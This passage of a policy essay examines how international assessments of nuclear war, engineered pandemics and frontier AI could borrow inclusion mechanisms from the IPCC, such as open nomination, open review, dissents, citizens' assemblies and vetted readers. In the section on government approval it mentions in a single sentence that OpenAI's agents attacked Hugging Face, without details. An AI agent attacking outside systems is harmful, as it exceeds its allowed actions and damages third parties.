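The proposed division of procedures did not happen. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a purely scientist-led process at the UN might dilute the content on risks without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments, but the General Assembly chose something close to such a process. The UN AI Panel produced its first report in four months instead of several years, largely because no government had to agree to the text. The two bodies are more alike than the proposal intended, since scientists control both and both aim to report every year.

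Governments' main chance to take part is the Global Dialogue, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, five days after the preliminary report came out. IPCC governments, by contrast, can comment on a report while it is still a draft. The panel has promised to take account of the Dialogue's outcomes in its later work, which includes a first comprehensive report in 2027 and shorter briefs on subjects such as child safety and the environment. If governments' comments lead to visible changes in the 2027 report, the panel may gain some of the acceptance that the IPCC wins through review, without giving governments a veto. Oweke cautions that the briefs will get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

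The Safety Report does not have the permanent international host that Pouget and colleagues wanted for it. Among the possible hosts they considered, the network of AI safety institutes had few members, the OECD would struggle to include China as an equal, and the International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, was often funded project by project. For the 2026 edition, Britain's AI Security Institute still ran the secretariat with Mila, the research institute in Quebec that Bengio founded.

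Pouget and colleagues also say that, at a minimum, the countries most involved in developing advanced AI should take part. China nominated an adviser for the 2026 edition, but the United States is not among the countries listed. The UN AI Panel has members from both countries, although the American government voted against their appointment.

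## Which inclusion mechanisms still make sense

Neither AI assessment has line-by-line government approval or regional chapters. Both kept some geographical balance, though in the Safety Report it is mainly among the advisers. Assessments of other risks may need different choices. A mechanism is worth copying if it serves one of the five grounds for inclusion (local knowledge, error-checking, values, acceptance and capacity) and the condition it needs either holds for that risk or is something organisers can create.

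The table gives verdicts on eight mechanisms from climate assessment and, in the last three rows, three that it relied on less. Each entry starts with whether the condition holds. "Keep" means organisers should use the mechanism much as it stands, "change" means they should use it in another form, and "drop" means their time and money would do more good elsewhere. These verdicts are judgements, because nobody has tested most of the mechanisms on existential or AI risk.

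| Mechanism | Ground it serves | Condition it needs | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemics | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open nomination with regional balance | Acceptance, error-checking | Qualified people in many countries who hear of the call | Yes; keep | Yes; keep | Partly; change |
| Paired chairs from richer and poorer countries | Acceptance, values | Staff for both chairs | If funded; change | If funded; change | If funded; change |
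| Paid time, travel and translation | Capacity | Money from funders with no stake in the findings | If funded; keep | If funded; keep | If funded; keep |
| Training for new authors | Capacity | Reports that recur, so that authors use their training again | Partly; change | If reports recur; keep | Yes; keep |
| Literature in other languages and local knowledge | Local knowledge | Sources that other people can check | Yes; keep | Partly; keep | Partly; change |
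| Regional chapters | Local knowledge | Effects that differ by region and that people there can observe | Yes; keep, with smaller regions | Partly; change | Mostly no; drop |
| Open expert review | Error-checking | Evidence that reviewers can read | Mostly yes; keep | Partly; change | Partly; change |
| Line-by-line government approval | Acceptance | Time to negotiate, and governments that will let unwelcome findings stand | No; drop | Partly; change | No; drop |
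| Published dissents | Error-checking, values | Members who can disagree openly | Yes; keep | Yes; keep | Yes; keep |
| Citizens' deliberation | Values | A choice about values, and officials who will respond | Partly; change | Partly; change | Partly; change |
| Vetted access for individuals | Error-checking | Holders of evidence who will admit people the panel chose | No; drop | Partly; keep | Partly; keep |

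### Choosing and supporting the authors

An open call lets scientists apply without waiting for a government office to nominate them. Hughes and colleagues report complaints from scientists in developing countries that their national contact does not know the right experts or prefers people with political connections. Some have entered the IPCC through an international organisation, a charity or another country's contact instead. The UN's open call for its AI panel drew 65 applicants for every seat.

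But an open call misses experts who don't hear about it. Members of the IPCC's Bureau publicise calls in their regions and suggest experts where nominations leave gaps. They also judge a candidate's publication record by what is normal in the candidate's region, which people running an open call from New York might not do.

Many countries have agronomists, doctors and virologists suited to assessing nuclear war and engineered pandemics. For frontier AI, only the people who have built leading systems are concentrated in a few countries. People who can judge evidence or social effects are spread much more widely. Organisers of an AI panel should therefore keep regional balance but also limit how many members any one developer employs or funds.

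Pairing chairs from a richer and a poorer country helps with acceptance and gives the poorer country's chair some say over which questions come first. But a chair without staff has little influence. At the IPCC, the richer country's government has traditionally paid for the office that supports a Working Group, and nearly all of that office was based at its co-chair's institution. Hughes and colleagues conclude that, as a result, the scientific outlook and contacts of richer countries dominated the reports. The IPCC has since tried to ensure that the other co-chair has staff too, but it relies on that chair's government to provide them, which is hardest for the countries that most need the help. A common fund for both offices would remove this dependence for any of the three risks.

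The IPCC's trust fund covers travel and the translation of summaries into the official UN languages, but it does not pay authors for their time. Yulia Yamineva, who has studied participation in the IPCC, told Hughes and colleagues that giving people access doesn't automatically make participation inclusive. Unpaid time is probably the bigger obstacle, since some authors leave as the work drags on. Paying 40 panel members for one day a week would require the equivalent of eight full-time salaries. At an assumed $150,000 each, that comes to $1.2 million a year, less than OpenAI spends in three days on its review of past agent runs.

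Velasco and colleagues note that the UN's regular budget gives the radiation committee stability but limits its size, while the IPCC's reliance on voluntary donors may affect its priorities or timetable. An AI panel has a further reason for caution about voluntary funding, because the firms best able to pay are the ones whose products it assesses.

Authors also need to know how to do the work. In *AR7 Idea Generation Workshop*, De Meyer, Steller and colleagues (2024) report on a September 2023 meeting in London of about 170 policymakers, practitioners and IPCC authors from 62 countries. They found that first-time authors are often poorly prepared because an IPCC assessment differs from an academic literature review. Later, the authors running a chapter may overrule them and cut their text, which can be bruising. A new author from a country with few former IPCC authors has fewer people to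 ask for advice beforehand.

De Meyer and colleagues suggest training for everyone, mentoring by veterans, and professional facilitators to help the people who run chapter meetings. IPCC support staff already train authors to review literature, express uncertainty and deal with the media.

Training is most useful when authors can apply it to more than one report. Members of the UN AI Panel serve until February 2029, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, so someone who learns from one annual report can improve the next. The nuclear war panel has only one report due, in 2027, so a short course at the start would suit it better than a long programme. A panel on engineered pandemics should also teach authors to handle dangerous findings safely.

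### Local evidence without regional chapters

Organisers can include local knowledge without giving each region a chapter, but judging sources that have not been peer reviewed is harder. Some IPCC authors told De Meyer and colleagues that, while writing the sixth assessment, they had to invent methods for assessing unfamiliar evidence or left it out because they had no time. Workshop participants wanted researchers to publish methods for assessing project reports and for combining Indigenous and local knowledge with science before the next assessment. The IPCC's biodiversity counterpart has a task force on Indigenous and local knowledge, but Velasco and colleagues point out that reconciling different kinds of knowledge makes its assessments more complex.

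For nuclear war, the most useful local sources are probably records of crops, diets and grain stores, which agronomists can check. No local record of an engineered pandemic exists, but accounts of past outbreaks can show how people respond to quarantine or vaccination.

AI assessments already use material that hasn't been peer reviewed. According to Bommasani, the International AI Safety Report selects sources for their originality, their impact, and their openness about methods, limitations and opposing views. A careful Amharic report on election deepfakes might do well on openness but badly on impact, because few researchers elsewhere can read or cite it. An AI panel should therefore publish separate criteria for local evidence and have a fluent speaker check that evidence. Machine translation could widen the search, but the panel shouldn't rely on it alone, because the UN AI Panel has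 reported medical mistranslations.

Regional chapters have a mixed record even for climate change. Participants at the London workshop developed 59 ideas for making IPCC reports more useful. Of these, 25 mentioned regional or local information, although the report on impacts already has chapters for every region. De Meyer and colleagues suggest that the data may not exist, that the chapters may not address what officials have to decide, or that officials may be unable to find what they need. Some participants objected that Asia and Africa each contain four or five areas with different climate impacts.

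Regional averages would also be misleading for nuclear war. In the more severe scenarios of Xia and colleagues, China loses far more of its food than India does, so an average for Asia would describe neither country. Regional chapters still make sense because food supplies differ so much, but authors should group countries by crops, food reserves and dependence on imports.

For engineered pandemics, regional chapters should cover how quickly local laboratories would notice an unusual disease, how many patients hospitals could treat and whom people would trust.

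The case for regional chapters in AI assessments is that they guarantee space for places the main text might neglect. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has praised the UN AI Panel's science as "drawn from every region" (Capital FM, *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*). But members from every region can still write a report whose evidence comes mostly from two countries, and a regional chapter would make the lack of evidence from elsewhere obvious.

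Continents are a poor way to organise this evidence. A safeguard that fails in Portuguese can affect Brazil, Mozambique and Portugal, which belong to different regional groups. The UN puts the United States and Denmark in the same group, yet AI seems to affect their workers differently. Every regional chapter would have to repeat the same global argument about loss of control. If the UN AI Panel divided its work this way, three resident members would be available for an Eastern European chapter, whether or not any of them knew about schools, jobs or elections there.

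The IPCC's experience suggests that relying on regional chapters has another drawback. When planners of the sixth assessment dropped separate chapters on adaptation and left the subject to the regional ones, the summary writers found too little material on adaptation to draw on and too few specialists to write it. An AI panel that did the same could lose its expertise on cyberattacks or child safety.

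An AI panel should therefore drop regional chapters and, in each subject chapter, compare evidence from different languages, income levels and institutions, stating where it found none. National bodies can then adapt the findings, which also saves the panel from writing advice for places it knows little about. In Bangladesh, for example, a research institute translated the IPCC's material on risk and adaptation for local decision-makers, and the country now shares its experience with its neighbours.

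### Open review when reviewers can't read everything

Reviewers can inspect most of the evidence on the effects of nuclear war, but only some of the evidence on engineered pandemics and frontier AI. Abandoning open review for those two risks would lose the checks outsiders can still make.

Suppose a draft cites a confidential trial in which an AI model raised the share of novices who completed a laboratory task from 10% to 20%. Authors could withhold the task and the method but disclose the number of participants. If each group had 20 people, the result would be two successes against four, which could easily happen by chance. With 200 in each group, it would be 20 against 40, a gap that chance would rarely produce. A statistician in any country could therefore tell if the trial was too small, without learning anything dangerous.

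When a finding is restricted, authors should publish whatever details they safely can, including the sample size, the comparison group, the range of results and the number of related tests. Anyone could review those details, and vetted reviewers who had not written the chapter would check the rest. People who saw only the published details could not tell whether the data holder had falsified the data, but they could raise questions for the vetted reviewers to pursue.

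Publishing every comment, as the IPCC does, could be dangerous. A virologist correcting a paragraph might explain exactly why a method would work. A panel on engineered pandemics would need a small team to screen comments, remove the dangerous details, and publicly note each removal so that the team could not remove criticism unnoticed. For AI, publishing comments would also let readers see which changes a developer had requested and how the authors had responded.

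Open review also brings in local knowledge. According to Hughes and colleagues, IPCC reviewers often point authors to studies from regions that international journals cover poorly. This works even when some evidence is restricted, since a reviewer who cannot see a company's tests may still know of a public incident in her own country.

### Government approval when the science moves within months

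The IPCC's two rounds of review take about 16 weeks, almost as long as the UN AI Panel took to write its preliminary report. A draft sent out on 1 July 2026 would have reached delegates in late October at the earliest, followed by an approval session that normally lasts five days. During those months, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and British testers published their results on GPT-6 Astra. Delegates would have had to either approve a summary that omitted both or restart the review.

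Some findings about AI stay valid for longer. The reasons a test can mislead do not change every few months, and governments could take longer to negotiate a report on jobs or education. But they would then have the most time to argue about the subjects on which their economic interests differ most.

Approval also gives companies a route into the text. In the first two assessments, outside organisations, including industry groups, could intervene during line-by-line approval. At the 1995 session on physical science, observers saw the Global Climate Coalition, an American industry group, in contact with the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations, and these contacts appeared to be delaying progress. The IPCC restricted this kind of participation. AI developers could still lobby a friendly delegation in private, and one determined government could then remove a sentence.

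Dropping approval is risky because a panel that ignores governments may write an accurate report that nobody uses. Oweke describes the balance as fragile, since governments need assessments that take account of political realities while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. Wide involvement does not guarantee acceptance either. More than 400 experts worked on an international assessment of agriculture between 2005 and 2008, and Velasco and colleagues note that the United States, Canada and Australia were among the countries that rejected the result, which criticised industrial farming.

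One alternative is to put governments in a separate body from the experts. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended a council of 40 member states, a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts and four working groups of similar size to the committee. Such a council might involve as many governments as the IPCC, where only about 40 take an active part. If its seats rotated among regions, it would also include countries that seldom speak at the IPCC. The UN chose a panel of 40 experts without such a council.

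An AI panel could still ask governments for questions each year, take their written comments during expert review, and publish both the comments and its replies. Authors would have the final say. Officials would have a reason to read the draft, which seems to be a large part of how participation builds acceptance, but no single delegation could delay the report.

For nuclear war, the science changes slowly enough to leave time for approval, but Britain, France and Russia voted against creating the panel. Consensus approval would let any of them remove findings it disliked. The panel should invite their comments, because their freely given agreement would carry unusual weight, but it should not need their permission.

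Government approval would be more useful for pandemics, because governments have a recent agreement to carry out and health ministries would be the main users. Governments could approve the report's questions and leave its wording to the authors, as some of those consulted by Hughes and colleagues suggested for antimicrobial resistance. A government might try to keep laboratory accidents off the list of questions, so a report on engineered pandemics would need a safeguard, such as letting governments add questions but not remove any that the authors consider necessary.

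### Publishing dissents

Once governments no longer approve the text, experts' disagreements become easier to publish. Tucker and colleagues argue that 40 experts from different disciplines and regions can be expected to disagree, and that the UN AI Panel should make contested points visible. The IPCC's principles already allow members to have differing views recorded when they fail to agree.

Published dissents are most valuable for extreme outcomes, which a search for consensus may leave out. Bommasani notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. If 30 members think that loss of control is very unlikely within ten years and ten think it fairly likely, a sentence that all 40 can accept will probably be too vague to be useful.

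A panel could publish how many members support each main finding, with a short statement of reasons from those who disagree. Readers should not treat the count as a poll of scientists. Organisers choose members partly for balance, so nine supporters out of ten could correspond to a much smaller or larger majority in the field.

Dissenters' reasons are more useful than the fact that they dissented. Three members of WHO's group on pathogen origins had their names removed from its report, which shows that they disagreed but not necessarily about what. Some scientists might be punished at home for contradicting their government, so a panel should let them publish their reasons anonymously. It should also publish dissenters' financial interests, because otherwise an AI developer could use a member to cast doubt on an unwelcome finding. Lobbyists may still exploit honest disagreement, but hiding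 it would also mislead readers.

### The NeurIPS pilots

Bommasani wants the NeurIPS conference to look for consensus where AI researchers have not yet formed one. He proposes three cheap pilots:

- A standing working group would meet throughout the year and present its conclusions at a special session.
- A one-year track for papers would favour surveys of researchers' views, analyses of conflicting evidence, and protocols that say in advance what researchers would conclude if a certain result appeared.
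- A debate in the main programme would address an unsettled question, with surveys of the community before and after the conference.

He suggests starting with questions that depend on technical expertise and that policymakers already need answered. One is which tests of an AI model are valid, reliable and affordable. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to use state-of-the-art evaluations, but scientists have not agreed which ones qualify. Another is how to decide which models a law should cover. An executive order by President Biden set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Some researchers defend such thresholds, others think computing power is a poor guide to risk, and a third group would combine it with other measures.

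He expects objections from attendees, many of whom may think a scientific conference should stay out of policy, while others may think AI researchers disagree too much. He replies that NeurIPS already accepts work on policy and shapes consensus by deciding which papers to publish. Researchers who disagree about how dangerous AI is may still agree on how to measure the danger, or on what evidence would narrow their disagreement. Climate scientists also disagreed strongly before the IPCC's sustained work brought them closer.

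The pilots would be good for catching errors, because thousands of specialists, rather than a small panel, could challenge a claim. They would do less to win acceptance from governments, which have no role in the conference, or to bring in local knowledge. Online participation would help people who cannot get visas, as Bommasani suggests, and NeurIPS already reviews papers on a public website.

His proposal is weakest on the influence of industry, which sends many attendees, supplies some of the conference's leaders and provides much of its funding. He thinks the conference can manage this through conflict-of-interest rules like those for reviewing papers. Those rules cover individual papers, but a survey's results also depend on who attends. Suppose 60% of attendees from industry trust a particular test and 30% of academics do. With equal numbers of each, 45% of the room trusts it. If industry's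 share rises to 80%, 54% of the room trusts it, though nobody has changed their mind. Organisers should publish the results by employer and region, and compare the same people's answers before and after the debate.

Bommasani wrote the proposal before the UN AI Panel began work, and he warned that parallel efforts can fragment a consensus. NeurIPS could avoid this by passing its results, along with the dissenting arguments, to the UN AI Panel and the Safety Report. The debate and surveys are the best first pilot, because they would show how much researchers disagree before a working group spends a year looking for common ground.

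### Citizens' deliberation on values

Researchers at a conference have no special authority over which risks other people should accept. Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to deliberate on policies for reducing existential risk, and a wider pool of ordinary citizens to approve those policies. They take their idea of democracy from the political theorist Hélène Landemore. It requires many people with different ways of thinking to have equal power, discuss the issue and then combine their preferences, for example by voting.

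Cremer and Kemp cite surveys in which the public shows little support for using nuclear weapons and strong support for action on climate change. Assemblies on climate change have recommended policy changes in many sectors and laws against large-scale environmental destruction. Participants often become more concerned as they learn about a subject. Cremer and Kemp accept that such surveys are hard to interpret, and note that answers about extinction and future generations depend heavily on how researchers frame the question.

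Evidence from citizens' assemblies suggests that citizens can handle a difficult subject, but not that they are better at estimating how likely a danger is. Critics complain that the public is too cautious about genetically modified crops and nuclear power. This caution could protect people from a dangerous technology, or deny them one that would reduce another risk. An assembly can legitimately decide how to weigh those dangers, but first it needs experts to estimate them.

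McNeil argues that political assumptions determine what a panel counts as an opportunity or a risk, even when the panel claims to be strictly scientific. This is a strong reason to consult citizens before authors choose which outcomes to compare. A citizens' assembly on AI could consider whether people would accept slower access to medical tools in return for longer safety tests. An assembly on engineered pandemics could discuss which dangerous experiments are worth the risk, and one on nuclear war could discuss how countries should share scarce food. Authors could then show which policies perform best under each set of priorities without recommending one.

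Cremer and Kemp's proposal would have to change, because bodies such as the IPCC and the UN AI Panel are not allowed to prescribe policy and so have no recommendations for citizens to approve. Governments could later ask a second assembly to consider their policies. But if no official has to respond to the citizens, their discussion may be an expensive addition to the report with no practical effect.

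Representing people differs from representing states. A global lottery for 100 people would on average select about 18 Indians, 17 Chinese and four Americans, and most countries would have nobody. Several regional assemblies would cover more places but might reach conflicting answers. Such disagreement would be useful to authors, who could stop assuming that one set of values suits everyone.

### An illustration: ten readers for a 40-member panel

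Neither an assembly nor a full panel can read everything about frontier AI, so vetted access remains necessary. In a hypothetical example, a 40-member panel appoints ten people to read restricted evidence, two from each of the five UN regional groups, after checking their employers, finances and record of keeping secrets. Its organisers also consider drawing all ten from countries with frontier developers. dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* reports that American and Chinese companies develop almost all leading general-purpose models, so this group would have five Americans and five Chinese.

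Consider three documents that a panel might ask to see:

1. A developer's complete list of the tests it ran on an unreleased model, including those the model failed. Both groups could read it under contract. The frontier group would more easily notice that a standard test was missing, and the regional group would more easily notice that the developer had tested the model only in English and Mandarin.
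2. Examples of dangerous biological advice that the model gave. Both groups might contain someone able to judge it, and neither group's nationality makes its members more careful. Only the two or three members with the right expertise should read the details.
3. An American intelligence report on another country's AI programme. The five Americans might obtain clearance, but they could not discuss it with their Chinese colleagues. The regional group could include at most two Americans. Neither group could assess the document together.

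The frontier group has more experience building models and perhaps easier access to the companies, but its members are also more likely to have worked for them or to depend on them for future jobs. The group could split evenly on matters where the US and China disagree, and other governments would have little reason to trust either half.

The regional group brings a wider range of assumptions, languages and experience of AI's effects, and governments without frontier developers would probably accept its findings more readily. It has less technical knowledge, though it could recover some by questioning frontier developers' current employees and appointing former ones. It is also more exposed to decisions by a single government. An order like the American one of June 2026, if applied to the panel, would exclude at least eight of the ten regional readers and five of the ten in the frontier group.

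How the two groups' leak risks compare depends on what causes leaks. If readers leak independently of one another, the risk is the same for either group. If leaks happen because governments put pressure on their citizens, and each government has a 2% chance of succeeding, a group drawn from ten countries has an 18% risk of a leak and a group drawn from two has a 4% risk. Assuming the same 2% for every government understates the frontier group's risk, since the American and Chinese governments probably have the strongest motive to obtain each other's secrets.

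Vetting could also leave regional seats empty. The United Nations appointed only three AI panel members from Eastern Europe and four from Latin America and the Caribbean. If each member had an even chance of passing, independently of the others, a panel with the UN's composition could fill all ten seats only about a third of the time. With eight members from each region, the chance would be about 84%. Organisers who want a balanced group of readers therefore need to consider that balance when they choose the whole panel. The frontier group would be harder to fill, because the UN AI Panel has only four American and Chinese members and would have to recruit at least six outsiders.

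The regional group is the better choice for commercial and dangerous evidence, provided that it includes some people who have worked for a developer. Neither design solves the problem of state secrets. Washington's cooperation is also uncertain. *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (Euronews, 2026) reports that China and Russia voted for the UN AI Panel's members while the United States voted against. Companies may cooperate when their government does not, but they can withdraw access if the findings embarrass them.

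For engineered pandemics, a similar group could include more virologists and fewer AI specialists. A vetted group is not worth creating for nuclear war, because the panel can study its effects without seeing secret war plans, and governments would be unlikely to show those plans to people chosen by a UN panel.

Cremer and Kemp warn that the threat of nuclear war led the United States to adopt unprecedented secrecy, which weakened democratic control of the military and had little clear benefit in preventing the spread of weapons. A group of vetted readers could create the same problem on a smaller scale. The panel should give its readers fixed terms and publish their names, the documents they asked for and any refusals. If vetting rejects every candidate from a region, the panel should leave those seats empty and note the vacancies beside the finding, instead of filling them from a country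 that already has readers.
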